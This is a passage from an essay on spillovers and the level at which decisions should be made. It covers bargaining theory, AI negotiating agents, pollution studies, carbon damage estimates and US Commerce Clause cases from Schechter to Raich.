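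Charges and liability still need a tax authority or a court with power over both sides, but the authority or court does not have to make the decision itself. A global body could, for example, limit emissions with a worldwide charge on carbon dioxide and still let the council choose the route.

Coase recognized that bargaining has costs. People have to find the other party, negotiate, draw up a contract, and check that it is kept, and they won't bargain when this costs more than they would gain. One solution is for a single owner to buy both properties and decide for both, which is roughly what a firm does. Coase called the government a "super-firm" that can issue orders without buying anything, though it lacks the competition that keeps ordinary firms in check. He thought government regulation was particularly likely to help with smoke, because smoke affects so many people. But he also thought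 it would often be best to do nothing, because regulating would cost more than it gained.

Coase's reasoning can favour central decision as well as local bargains. Two neighbours who can't bargain cheaply have a reason to merge, and the same might seem true of eight billion people. Coase's answer was that administration has its own costs, which grow as one organization takes on more kinds of activity.

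### Too many deals, and too little honesty

If every pair of local units needs its own agreement, N units need N(N−1)/2 of them. Ten towns would need 45 agreements, 200 countries would need 19,900, and eight billion people would need about 32 quintillion. This count overstates the difficulty, since most pairs have nothing to settle and 200 governments can sign a single treaty. But a treaty also tempts each government to stay out and let the others sign, and even two parties can fail to agree when each knows something the other doesn't.

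Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that this second problem has no general solution. Suppose the village has a right to quiet nights and the town wants to buy it. Each knows what the nights are worth to itself, but knows only that their value to the other is between $0 and $100,000 a year, with every amount equally likely. They should trade whenever the nights are worth more to the town, which happens half the time.

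The village and the town might each write down a price and, if the town's is higher, trade at the midpoint. Each then has a reason to misstate what the nights are worth to it. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, a village that values its nights at $40,000 asks for about $51,700, and a town that values them at $60,000 offers about $48,300. The offer is below the asking price, so they don't trade and together lose a possible gain of $20,000.

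Myerson and Satterthwaite show that when the ranges of possible values overlap, no procedure achieves every worthwhile trade if people can refuse to take part and no outsider provides a subsidy. In this example, a trade is worthwhile 50% of the time, but even the best procedure produces one only about 28% of the time, when the nights are worth at least $25,000 more to the town than to the village.

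The loss is smaller than those percentages suggest, because the trades that fail are the ones with the least to gain. The best procedure yields an average gain of about $14,100 a year, which is 84% of the $16,700 that would result if every worthwhile trade went through. An outside subsidy could make the remaining trades happen, but it would have to average at least $16,700, as much as the entire gain from trade. If everybody knew that the nights were worth more to the town than they could possibly be to the village, both sides would always accept a fixed price between the two ranges of possible values.

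The theorem depends on people being free to refuse to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite earlier work by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, who found procedures that are always efficient and need no subsidy, but some people can expect to lose by taking part in them. A county that could compel the town and the village to take part could therefore do better than voluntary bargaining, even if it knew no more than they do. The gain, perhaps 16%, may or may not justify the compulsion.

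### Staying away from the table

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that economists had overlooked people's freedom to decide whether to take part in a voluntary bargain. People make this decision first, and only those who take part then bargain with one another.

Suppose ten villages each lose 10 a year to the plant's waste, and the plant will stop for a payment of 39. If all ten villages meet and share the cost, each pays 3.9 and ends up 6.1 better off. But a village that stays away knows the other nine will still pay, so it gains the full 10 without paying. More villages can stay away for the same reason until only four are left. If one of those four also stayed away, the remaining three would gain only 30 between them and wouldn't pay 39.

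So four villages might attend and pay 9.75 each, gaining 0.25, while the other six gain 10. The river would be clean, but every village would rather be one of the six. If attending cost even 0.3, nobody would come, and the villages would lose a joint gain of 61. Dixit and Olson find the same fragility in their model. Its outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. They suggest that a form of coercion could restore it. For example, a county might tax all ten villages.

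Ellingsen and Paltseva show that a party can gain by refusing to negotiate, even when the owners of a shared facility can exclude others from it. Two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together and split the cost equally, each gains 8. If one family refuses to negotiate, the other buys the poor cable alone and sells access for half of what it is worth. The family that refused then gains 10 and the buyer gains 5, for a total of 15 instead of 16. Each family would therefore prefer the other to be the buyer.

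This result depends on letting a family commit to ignoring every offer. In a later article, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen use a different model of negotiation and find that two parties always reach an efficient agreement. With three or more parties, efficient agreement can still be impossible because participation is voluntary.

Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, had people play Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory. The groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicted, particularly when there were more players. Letting them talk beforehand did little to help them coordinate. The finding about larger groups is surprising because, as Healy (2007) notes, an efficient outcome becomes less likely in one of the game's equilibria as the number of players grows. A laboratory group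 is tiny compared with the population that a country's emissions affect, so the experiment provides little evidence about bargains on that scale.

### When side payments get in the way

If the village can ask for money before it agrees to the bypass, both it and the town have a reason to seem more reluctant than they are. In *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation* (2007), the political economist Bård Harstad studies this problem for two districts or countries that are negotiating over their spillovers, each with private information. Side payments, and policies that differ between the two, allow an agreement to fit local conditions better, but they also create conflict, which causes delay.

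Harstad finds that requiring the same policy in both places is more efficient under some conditions, and that banning side payments is more efficient under others. This gives a reason for the uniform provision that Oates had assumed. If the town and the village must have the same limit on night-time lorries, the limit will suit one of them badly, but they will have less to argue about. Harstad also identifies cases in which a central government does better than two districts that try to cooperate, so the difficulties of bargaining can be a reason to move a decision to the central government.

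Harstad (2008) argues in *Do Side Payments Help?* that when the sides can pay each other, each gains by sending a negotiator who cares less about the project than it does, because a reluctant negotiator can hold out for a larger payment. These negotiators then approve too few projects. In Besley and Coate's legislature, by contrast, the town gained by electing someone who wanted more roads than its residents did. The direction of the misrepresentation depends on whether a place expects to be paid for agreeing or to share its costs with others.

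### AI agents as negotiators

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes giving everyone an AI agent that negotiates for them. He works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues that governments took over many decisions because millions of people couldn't find one another, state their terms and enforce a deal, and that agents could do all this for almost nothing.

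In one of Krier's examples, a child with asthma lives on a street that a delivery lorry wants to use. The family's agent quotes a high price for diesel fumes, and the lorry's agent decides whether to pay the residents or take another route. If a neighbour goes into labour, the agents drop the price and clear the road for her. No council has to choose between banning lorries and allowing them. Krier also imagines the agents of 10,000 residents immediately forming a coalition to negotiate with a factory.

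The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more cautious about the general idea. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, they agree that agents may be able to learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. An agent can hold many negotiations at once and keep going far longer than a person would. But this also creates problems. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to find the right person. Firms may make their prices harder to compare, and agents may withhold information to get a better deal. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the net effect on welfare is still an open empirical question.

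Readers of Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute blog raised related objections. One pointed out that some effort is useful because it shows that a person really cares. Forty villagers who attend a council hearing show this in a way that forty automatic messages wouldn't. Another reader warned of bottlenecks as the number of attempted bargains grows, and noted that sellers may have no interest in using computing power to haggle with every customer.

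In an earlier example, the bypass was worth $10 million to the town and cost each of eight billion strangers a tenth of a cent, or $8 million in all. Compensating everyone would leave the town $2 million, so it would come out ahead only if each payment cost less than a fortieth of a cent to arrange. No human institution could arrange payments that cheaply, but software agents might, if the strangers' agents reported the losses honestly.

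### What cheaper communication leaves unsolved

Cheap agents would remove much of the cost of finding people, talking to them, drafting contracts and checking simple facts, and would make bargains among many people easier to handle. They may do less about delays that people cause on purpose, which Barry, Hatfield and Kominers call voluntary transaction costs in *Coasean Keep-away*. For example, a plant's owner might hide behind a chain of companies so that the town can't find anyone to make an offer to.

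Misreporting would remain too. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem holds even when submitting a price takes no effort, and a loyal agent would exaggerate on its owner's behalf, probably more skilfully than the owner could. Each of the eight billion strangers would have a reason to claim a full cent instead of a tenth of one, because one person's exaggeration would have almost no effect on whether the road went ahead. Together they would demand $80 million for a road worth $10 million.

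Krier proposes a solution to a smaller version of this problem, in which a developer needs the consent of a whole neighbourhood. The homeowners form a club, each privately states the least they would accept, and everyone receives the same price if the deal goes through. He argues that homeowners then do best by answering honestly. But suppose the developer would pay up to $5 million in total to 100 homeowners, and the true minimum is $10,000 for 99 of them and $60,000 for the other. At a common price of $60,000, the deal costs $6 million and fails, though the minimums add up to only $1.05 million. If the club instead paid each homeowner their stated minimum, the deal would go through, but they would all have a reason to overstate it. Krier would also charge a fee to people who name very high prices, which would discourage bluffing but also penalize the honest homeowner who wants $60,000.

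Bargaining also cannot decide who starts with which rights. If every stranger had a right not to be affected by the bypass, the town would need eight billion permissions, and any one person could block the road. If the town had a right to build regardless, the strangers would have to pay it to stop, and probably wouldn't bother. Krier accepts that the initial assignment of rights is a collective choice. He would begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and let democratic politics revise them.

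The starting point may also affect whether people reach a deal, not just who pays. Segal and Whinston (2013) examine this question in *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, where they treat property rights as the position people fall back on if negotiations fail.

Unequal wealth causes a different problem. Krier notes that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute because he needs cash now. Both sides would prefer the deal to no deal, but the low price would reflect his poverty rather than how much the pollution matters. Krier suggests public funding for basic agents, and a separate kind of negotiation with equal votes for matters such as a neighbourhood's character. Somebody would still have to decide which matters go to a vote and which to the highest bidder. A commenter on his essay also worried that rich people's more powerful agents could cheat the payment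 system.

Agents need someone to enforce their agreements, and Krier leaves this to the state. He also leaves the state to handle dangers like Bostrom's easily made bomb, since nobody can bargain with a person who wants to destroy a city. Having the city's residents pay each potential bomber to refrain would be absurd and would attract more bombers.

Bargains can also harm people who take no part in them. The town and the village might settle their dispute by moving the road next to a hamlet that neither consulted. Cheap agents would help the hamlet if it had both an agent and a right that the others had to buy. Animals have neither, and children depend on adults to speak for them.

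Future generations can't bargain. If people alive now appointed an agent for them, the agent would be no more accountable to them than the legislators Tännsjö objected to, and would have none of their money to offer. We could in effect charge them for a cleaner world by also leaving them a larger public debt, but we would set the price and the terms, and they could not refuse.

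## How far spillovers reach and how large they are

A town that can't bargain with everyone its road affects may still decide well if the people it leaves out have little at stake. The first premise of the numbered argument is that every choice affects everyone, but it doesn't specify how much. A choice could affect all eight billion people and still do nearly all its good or harm within a few miles.

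### An effect that reaches everyone

Suppose a choice changes one person's life by one unit, and she passes 5% of the change to each of ten people she deals with. Each of them passes 5% of what he receives to each of ten new people, and so on. The number of people affected grows tenfold at each step, so ten steps are enough to reach everyone alive. The table also shows what happens if each person passes on 12% instead of 5%.

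| Steps away | People at this step | Each person's share at 5% | All their shares at 5% | All their shares at 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.00000625 | 0.0625 | 2.07 |
| 10 | 10 billion | about one ten-trillionth | 0.001 | 6.19 |

At 5%, each step adds half as much as the one before, so everyone else on earth receives a total of only about one unit, the same as the first person. Nearly 94% of that goes to the 11,110 people within four steps of her, roughly the population of the town with the bypass. If she and all of them lived in that town, a council that considered only its own residents would overlook about 3% of the total effect of its decision.

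At 12%, each step adds 1.2 times as much as the one before. Someone ten steps away still receives less than a billionth of a unit, but the indirect effects over ten steps add up to about 31 units. The same council would overlook about 77% of its choice's total effect. One stranger's share is negligible in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether strangers matter as a group.

Suppose each person passes a fraction f of an effect to each of n new contacts. The total at step k is then (nf)^k times the direct effect. If nf is below 1, the totals shrink, and the indirect effects of an endless chain add up to nf/(1 − nf) times the direct effect. If nf is above 1, the totals grow until the chain runs out of new people. Epidemiologists use a similar rule for outbreaks, which die out when each case causes fewer than one new case on average.

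The model leaves out several things. Real contacts overlap, since my friends tend to know one another, and this slows the spread. Effects can have opposite signs, as when a café on the old road loses customers and a garage on the new one gains them. Some small effects disappear, while others cross a threshold and become large, as when a minute's delay makes someone miss the last train. Nobody has measured f for human choices in general, so we can't use the model to determine whether most choices resemble the 5% case or the 12% case, only to show that the first premise could be true in either.

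### When local shocks don't average out

Economists have studied a version of this problem in production. If an economy has 10,000 equal-sized firms whose good and bad years are independent, and each firm's output typically moves by 10%, average output typically moves by only about 0.1% because most of the firms' movements cancel.

When sectors of an economy buy from one another, trouble in one can spread to its customers, and from them to their customers. Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues (2012), in *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, find that these local shocks cause sizeable swings in the whole economy only when some sectors are much more important suppliers than others. Otherwise the shocks largely average out. The number of links in the network makes no difference by itself.

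Suppose that one of the 10,000 firms runs the power grid, and that a 10% fall in its output cuts every other firm's by 2%. An ordinary shock to that firm then moves average output about twenty times as much as all the independent shocks together.

Showing that everything is connected is therefore not enough to support the numbered argument. The contractor who builds the bypass probably has an indirect link to every business in the country, yet a late delivery of bitumen will hardly matter to any of them. A failure at a major port might matter to thousands. But even a hub's large effects may not be spillovers that anyone needs to correct. Much of the effect that suppliers and customers have on each other works through prices, and a grid operator whose customers pay for reliable power already has a reason to prevent outages.

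### Deaths across state lines

Air pollution is easier to trace than influence or trade because scientists can model its path through the atmosphere. In *Premature mortality related to United States cross-state air pollution*, Dedoussi, Eastham and colleagues (2020) estimated how many early deaths burning fuel in each of the 48 contiguous states causes in every other state. They used a model of atmospheric chemistry to link emissions from seven sectors, including power stations, road traffic and buildings, to pollution in the air people breathe. They then applied estimates of how much fine particles and ozone raise the risk of death.

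In 2005, 53% of the deaths from a state's emissions occurred outside that state. The share fell to 45% in 2011 and 41% in 2018, although the 2018 figure uses emissions forecast from the 2011 inventory. A 41% share is still a large spillover, about twice the critical value of κ in the earlier road-repair example, though the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

The exchange between states is very uneven. Wyoming and North Dakota cause many deaths elsewhere relative to their populations, because they have few residents and many people live downwind. In New York, by contrast, emissions from other states caused about 60% of the deaths from this pollution in 2011. West coast states cause roughly as many deaths in other states as other states cause in them, since no other state lies upwind and few people live downwind.

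A sector can send a large share of its harm across borders and still cause less cross-border harm than another sector. About 70% of the deaths from power-station emissions occur outside the emitting state, the highest share of any sector. But these emissions fell so much after 2005 that by 2018 commercial and residential sources, such as wood burning and waste treatment, caused 74% more out-of-state deaths than power stations did. The federal Cross-State Air Pollution Rule covered only power stations, but a regulator concerned with the number of deaths would also have considered commercial and residential sources.

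Dedoussi and colleagues put total deaths from US combustion emissions at about 66,000 in 2018. Under other assumptions about how pollution affects health, their estimates for each pollutant could be up to 65% lower or 125% higher. They say this uncertainty doesn't affect the pattern of exchange between states.

### State control or one national price?

*Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers* (Banzhaf and Chupp, 2010) directly tests Oates's trade-off between local governments that neglect spillovers and a central government that sets a uniform policy, using sulphur dioxide from power stations in 45 states.

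The study compares three ways of pricing each ton of pollution emitted, through a tax or tradable permits. In the ideal policy, each state's price equals the harm that a ton emitted there does to the whole country. Under state control, it equals only the harm inside the state. Under federal control, the price is the same everywhere, set at the best single level. One computer model estimates how much pollution power stations would remove at each price. Another tracks the pollution across the country and puts a money value on the illness and death it causes.

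The harm from a ton of emissions varies widely by state, which is the usual argument for local control. A ton emitted in Maine does $1,091 of harm, compared with $6,199 for a ton emitted in California. But only 16% of the harm from the average state's emissions falls within its own borders. In North Dakota, only $19 of the $1,110 in harm per ton falls within the state. The table gives net benefits compared with no control, in 2000 dollars.

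| Policy | Price per ton | Net benefit | Loss compared with ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $1,091 to $6,199 | $59.7 billion | None |
| State control | $19 to $4,975 | $40.9 billion | 31.5% |
| Uniform federal price | $3,912 | $59.6 billion | 0.2% |

The uniform price is far from ideal for many states. On average, it misses the ideal price by $1,092 a ton, while the states' own prices fall short by $2,592. The difference between these errors seems too small to explain why state control loses 165 times as much as the uniform price does.

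The shape of the cost curves explains the rest. Power stations can remove the first tons of sulphur dioxide cheaply, but the last tons are extremely expensive. Economists call marginal costs convex when the cost of removing one more ton rises faster and faster. A small price increase then leads power stations to remove much more pollution when prices are low, but changes little when prices are high because the stations have already removed nearly all they can.

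The loss from a wrong price is roughly half the error in the price multiplied by the resulting error in the amount removed. In Texas, the ideal price is $3,194, at which power stations remove 921,870 tons. The uniform price is $718 too high, but power stations remove less than 1% more, so the loss is about $1.2 million. Acting alone, Texas would set a price of $628, which is $2,566 too low. Power stations would then remove only 606,090 tons, for a loss of $516 million. This price error is 3.6 times as large as the error under the uniform price, but the loss is 430 times as large. If the cost curve were a straight line, the loss would grow with the square of the price error and be only about 13 times as large.

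State control always sets prices too low, in the range where mistakes cause large losses, because each state ignores harm to the others. The uniform price is too high in some places and too low in others, but it mostly errs where the curves are steep. The published version of *Fiscal federalism and interjurisdictional externalities* (Banzhaf and Chupp, 2012) adds that the opposite holds when marginal costs are concave, meaning they rise steeply at first and then level off. So two services with equally large spillovers and equally large differences between places could belong at different levels of government because their marginal costs have different shapes.

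The results for nitrogen oxides are more lopsided still. State control loses 76.2% of the possible benefit, and a uniform price loses 2.3%.

This is strong evidence for counting distant harm from power stations, but weak evidence for central planning of every detail. Setting a separate price for each state would gain only $114 million over the best uniform price. Banzhaf and Chupp cite a larger estimate by Muller and Mendelsohn, who put the gain at $300 million to $900 million if prices also reflect differences between individual plants, but even this is under 2% of the total benefit. A superintelligence that knew the circumstances of every state could therefore improve little on a good national price.

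Banzhaf and Chupp assume that governments do their jobs perfectly, except that states ignore outsiders and the centre sets one price for all states. They acknowledge that critics might accuse them of a "nirvana fallacy". Actual federal permit prices had ranged from $100 to $1,600 a ton, far below the $3,912 they recommend. Although the uniform price is better in total, ten of the 45 states would do better under state control.

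Where a benefit stays local, local decisions do better than a uniform national standard. Banzhaf and Chupp cite work by Dinan, Cropper and Portney on drinking water, which one town can treat with little or no effect on the next. Treatment costs more per person in small systems, and a uniform national standard could leave some households up to $774 a year worse off. Oates's theorem assumes there are no spillovers, so, as one would expect, it seems about right for drinking water and badly wrong for sulphur dioxide.

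The shares also depend on where the borders are. About 80% of the harm from California's pollution falls within the state, partly because California is large and partly because few people live downwind in Nevada. If North Dakota merged with the states downwind of it, most of its spillover would become a local effect, but the air would be no cleaner unless the new state set a higher price on pollution.

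### Do governments really ignore their neighbours?

The case against state control assumes that governments give no weight to harm outside their borders. Hatfield and Kosec offer some support for this in *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers*, which finds that US metropolitan areas with more local governments have dirtier air. Industrial cities might happen to have more governments, so the paper relies on differences in the number of governments that come from natural topography. It estimates that the extra pollution lowers house values by at least 3%.

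Rivers allow a closer test because water carries waste in a known direction. Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies*, studied what happened when the federal government let states issue and enforce their own water pollution permits. States took over at different times, so Sigman could compare the same monitoring station before and after the state upstream took control, which removes lasting differences between stretches of river. The data cover 501 stations from 1973 to 1995.

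Water quality was about 4% lower downstream of states that controlled their own permits. Sigman put the environmental cost to downstream states at $17 million in 1983, or about seven cents per American. Permit control two states upstream made almost no difference once she had allowed for the nearest state, apparently because the river broke down or diluted the waste along the way. The 4% estimate is somewhat fragile, since it falls to 2% and loses statistical significance with annual averages instead of summer ones. The cost estimate leaves out whatever downstream states spent on stricter controls of their own.

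The borders in Sigman's study do not move, but Brazil often redraws its county borders, and the number of counties rose from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000. Lipscomb and Mobarak used these changes in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers* (2017) to test whether pollution at a fixed point in a river rises when a border moves closer to it. They measured pollution by the oxygen that waste in the water uses up as it breaks down, which mainly indicates sewage.

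As a river approached the border where it left a county, pollution rose by 1.5% to 3% per kilometre, and it rose faster close to the border. Each extra border a river crossed added about 3%. A county split typically added one border and cut the distance to the exit from six kilometres to three, which together raised pollution by about 9%. That brought pollution at the average monitoring station close to the limit for recreational use.

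Counties don't split at random, so the places that split might have been getting dirtier anyway. Lipscomb and Mobarak therefore compare split counties with each other, according to how far the border moved. They also find no such pattern in pollution from soil erosion, which a county can't easily shift towards its neighbours. Satellite pictures show slightly more growth in night-time lights near the downstream borders. This fits local water experts' view that counties tolerate housing without sewers where the waste will flow into the next county.

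Some Brazilian river basins have committees in which upstream and downstream counties negotiate. Pollution rises by an estimated 2.1% per kilometre towards the border in basins without a committee and by 0.3% in basins with one. This difference would support bargaining over central decision, but it isn't statistically significant, and Lipscomb and Mobarak call the result suggestive. The committees were also new, and the 0.3% estimate uses only 23 monitoring stations.

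Township mergers in China are the reverse case. EPIC's *The Environmental and Economic Consequences of Internalizing Border Spillovers*, the abstract of a talk at the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, describes more than 3,000 mergers between 2002 and 2008. When a merger left a polluting firm in the middle of a township instead of at its edge, the firm received smaller subsidies and paid higher effective taxes. The abstract links these changes to lower emissions but also to lower productivity. Land prices near the old borders rose, so residents seem to have gained.

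Brazil may still have been right to create small counties. Szerman and a co-author found that new local governments there delivered more public services and that their areas had more economic activity over the long term, with no offsetting losses elsewhere. The gains were largest in remote areas that their former governments had neglected. These gains may justify a dirtier river, particularly if the counties can deal with the river as a separate issue.

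The evidence is weaker for rivers that cross national borders. Sigman's earlier study, *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers*, suggests that pollution may be substantially higher because countries neglect those downstream. But the estimates depend on how the study adjusts for other differences between countries.

### Do governments copy each other's budgets?

Governments can also affect one another when nothing physical crosses the border. If one state spends more on its schools, voters in the next may demand the same. In 1993 the economists Case, Rosen and Hines estimated that when a US state's neighbours spend an extra dollar per person, the state raises its own spending by more than 70 cents. They counted states as neighbours if they were close together or similar in ways such as income.

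In 2014 Isen found that local governments in Ohio changed their taxes and spending little, if at all, in response to their neighbours' budgets. He looked at places whose neighbours had held a referendum on a local tax. When a tax passes with 50.5% of the vote in one town and fails with 49.5% in another, the two towns are probably much alike, and luck may have decided which got the tax. If a town's budget affected its neighbours' budgets, the first town's neighbours should have changed their taxes or spending compared with the second town's neighbours, but they hardly did.

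A close referendum separates copying from coincidence better than a comparison of state budgets does. Similar states go through the same recessions and often face the same demands from voters, so their budgets can rise together even if neither responds to the other. Case, Rosen and Hines adjusted for several such influences but may have missed some, while a close referendum largely avoids the problem.

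Isen's design shows cause and effect more convincingly, so 70 cents is probably too high. His result doesn't quite refute that estimate, though, because a state government may watch other states more closely than an Ohio school district watches the district next door, and one small tax may be too little to set off any copying. The numbered argument calls for the same caution about cause and effect, because places that change together can look much more interdependent than they are.

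### Carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere instead of fading with distance as sewage does. A ton from the bypass therefore does the same harm as a ton from anywhere else, and almost none of that harm falls on the town.

In 2021 Bressler estimated that, if emissions remain high, about every 4,434 tons of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death by 2100. That is roughly what three and a half Americans emit over their lifetimes. If the world cut its emissions sharply, each ton would cause about half as many deaths. He counted only deaths related to temperature and left out those from floods, crop failures or war.

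Other economists estimate the total damage in dollars. Rennert and colleagues arrived at $185 per ton of carbon dioxide in 2022. Two years later, Bilal and Känzig put it at more than $1,000, mainly because they measured the effects of changes in the world's average temperature instead of local temperatures. Which estimate is right matters a great deal for how high a carbon tax should be, but very little for who bears the harm.

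Suppose the bypass adds 1,000 tons of emissions a year. At $185 a ton, the damage is $185,000 a year, and at Bressler's rate the emissions cause one death about every four and a half years. If everyone alive bore an equal share of the damage, the town's 10,000 residents would together bear 23 cents a year. A council that cared only about its residents would have almost no reason to count the carbon.

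This is the best example of a small act with a global effect. The tiny shares here add up to nearly all of the harm, unlike the distant shares in the 5% network.

### Large effects, detectable effects and unmeasured ones

How quickly an effect fades with distance matters more than how far it reaches. Carbon dioxide and the sulphur from power stations do most of their harm to people outside the jurisdiction that emits them, so local neglect is a serious problem. A major supplier's failure can also do great damage far away, though its contracts may already give it good reasons to avoid failing. River pollution matters to the next county or state, but Sigman's evidence gives little reason for concern much further downstream. Budget copying may be too small to detect. The bypass's effect on the price of bitumen is probably smaller still, and its noise stays in the area.

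Whether researchers can detect an effect is a poor guide to its importance. Sigman could find a harm of seven cents per American because it fell on particular stretches of river in particular years. If the harm had fallen evenly on everyone, comparing places would not have revealed it, even if it had been a thousand times larger, because every place would have changed together. Researchers can estimate the harm from carbon only because they know from physics how a ton of it warms the planet and from past weather what heat does to people.

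Cultural influence offers no such help. A song, a religious idea or a way of raising children can spread around the world without weakening, because each person who adopts it can pass on all of it. Ideas may therefore be closer to the 12% network than to the 5% one. When an influence arrives in different places at different times, as television did, researchers can sometimes compare the places that have it with those that don't yet. But this comparison misses any effect the influence has already had on both groups, and it can't show whether the change made people's lives better.

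## What happened when courts used effects to divide powers

A federal constitution gives some powers to the centre and leaves the rest to states or provinces. When the centre claims control of something local because it affects the whole country, and somebody objects, judges have to decide whether the effect is large enough to justify central power. They usually have much less evidence than the studies of rivers and power stations offer. Courts in the United States, the European Union and Canada have heard versions of the numbered argument for decades, and they have tried different rules for stopping it.

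### Chickens in Brooklyn

The US Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists. The Commerce Clause lets it regulate commerce among the states. Much federal law on wages, drugs and discrimination relies on this clause, so the reach of that law depends on which activities within a state count as affecting trade between states.

The defendants in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schechter Corp. v. United States* (1935) ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn. A federal code for the poultry trade fixed their workers' hours and wages, and stopped customers from picking out individual chickens. Almost all of New York's poultry came from other states, but the Court held that the interstate trade ended once the birds reached Brooklyn. The government argued that low wages let a slaughterhouse cut its prices, which lowered prices across the trade. The Court rejected this argument because rents, advertising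 and the number of staff also affect costs, so the same reasoning would let Congress control them too.

The Court ruled that Congress could regulate local conduct with a direct effect on interstate commerce, such as the use of unsafe equipment on a railway, but not conduct with only an indirect effect. A year later, in a case about coal mining, it added that the size of the effect made no difference, so Congress could not regulate conduct whose effect was enormous but indirect.

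Justice Benjamin Cardozo agreed with the result in *Schechter* but put more weight on degree. He quoted Learned Hand, a judge in the court below, who had called society "an elastic medium which transmits all tremors throughout its territory". Cardozo accepted this idea, which is very close to the first premise of the numbered argument, but denied that distant repercussions make a local activity national. If wages in a Brooklyn slaughterhouse were close enough to interstate commerce, he thought, almost everything would be. He didn't say how to measure such effects and saw no need to in this case.

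The Court later counted five federal laws that it had held to be beyond the commerce power between 1908 and 1936. In 1937 it changed course, upholding a national labour law and treating the reach of that power as a matter of degree. President Franklin Roosevelt was threatening to add Justices to the Court at the time, and historians still disagree about how much this influenced the change.

### Filburn's wheat

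The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) concerned the 1941 wheat crop of Roscoe Filburn, who kept dairy cattle and poultry on a small farm in Ohio. He grew some wheat each year, sold part of it, and used the rest for feed, flour and seed. A federal scheme allotted him 11.1 acres of wheat, but he sowed 23 and harvested 239 bushels from the extra land. The penalty was 49 cents a bushel, or $117.11 in total, and he owed it even if he used all the extra wheat on his own farm.

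Congress wanted to keep the price of wheat high by limiting the supply. In 1941 farmers who cooperated got about $1.16 a bushel, when the world price was 40 cents. Wheat that a farmer grows for his own use can lower the price in two ways. He may sell it if the price rises, and if he doesn't, he needs to buy less wheat from others. Filburn's own 239 bushels made no detectable difference, but the amount of wheat that farmers used at home varied from year to year by more than 20% of average production, easily enough to move the price. The Court held that Filburn was not exempt just because his own contribution was trivial, since it was far from trivial "taken together with that of many others similarly situated".

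Lawyers call this aggregation, which means judging an act by the summed effect of all acts of its kind. If 500,000 farmers each grew 239 extra bushels, each could truthfully say that his own share didn't matter, but together they would add about 120 million bushels to the supply. By the same reasoning, a council can't excuse its bypass on the grounds that one road has almost no effect on the climate.

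But every act belongs to many kinds, and the total effect depends on which kind a court picks. Filburn's planting was a case of growing too much wheat, feeding one's own animals, and providing for oneself instead of buying. Home cooking also belongs to the last kind, and it surely reduces restaurants' trade across the country. So when courts aggregate effects, an act's small size no longer protects it, unless another rule limits which kinds of act judges may add up.

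Filburn also affected other farmers only through the price of wheat, an effect that economists usually don't count as a spillover. It counted here because Congress wanted a higher price, so anyone who lowered it was working against that goal. By choosing the goal, the central government also determined what counted as a harmful spillover.

The Court left it to politics to decide whether this was fair. Wheat farmers had approved the quota in a referendum, with 81% in favour, and it would have lapsed if more than a third had voted against it. People who bought bread were also affected, but they had no vote.

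### Limits on adding up

For nearly sixty years after 1936, until *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down no federal regulation of private conduct for exceeding the commerce power. The case began in March 1992, when a student in his last year at a San Antonio high school brought a concealed handgun and five bullets to school. Texas charged him under state law but dropped the case the next day, when federal agents charged him under the Gun-Free School Zones Act of 1990.

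The government defended the Act with two arguments about effects. The first was that guns in schools lead to violent crime, which spreads costs through insurance and discourages travel. The second was that guns disrupt teaching, so pupils grow up less productive and the national economy suffers. The majority didn't deny these links, but objected that the first argument would let Congress regulate anything that might lead to crime, and the second anything that affects how productive people are, including marriage, divorce and what schools teach. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that he was "hard pressed to posit any activity" that Congress could not then control. He added that Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, had been unable to name one either.

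So the Court limited aggregation by five votes to four. Congress may add up the effects of economic activity, such as growing wheat, but carrying a gun near a school is not economic activity. The majority indicated that the Act might have survived if it had been an essential part of a wider economic scheme, or if it had required prosecutors to show that the particular gun had a link to interstate commerce.

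Congress followed the last suggestion in 1996 and passed almost the same ban, limited to guns that had moved in or otherwise affected interstate commerce. Most guns cross a state line between the factory and the owner, so the new law covers nearly the same conduct as the old one.

*United States v. Morrison* (2000) was a harder test of the rule because the evidence of effects was much better. A student in Virginia sued two fellow students who she said had raped her, using a federal law that let victims of gender-motivated violence claim damages. Congress had spent years collecting evidence that such violence costs the economy a great deal in medical bills and lost work. The Court struck down this part of the law, again by five to four. It held that Congress could not regulate noneconomic violent crime solely because its total effect on commerce is large. Better proof of the spillover could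 not have changed the result, because the rule excluded all crime of this kind.

The Court then read the word "economic" broadly in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005). Two Californians used cannabis for medical reasons, as their state allowed. One grew six plants at home, and federal agents destroyed them. The Court upheld the federal ban by six votes to three, relying largely on *Wickard*, because home-grown cannabis might end up in the illegal national market. The majority used a dictionary definition of economics that includes the production, distribution and consumption of commodities, which would also cover growing tomatoes for one's own salad.

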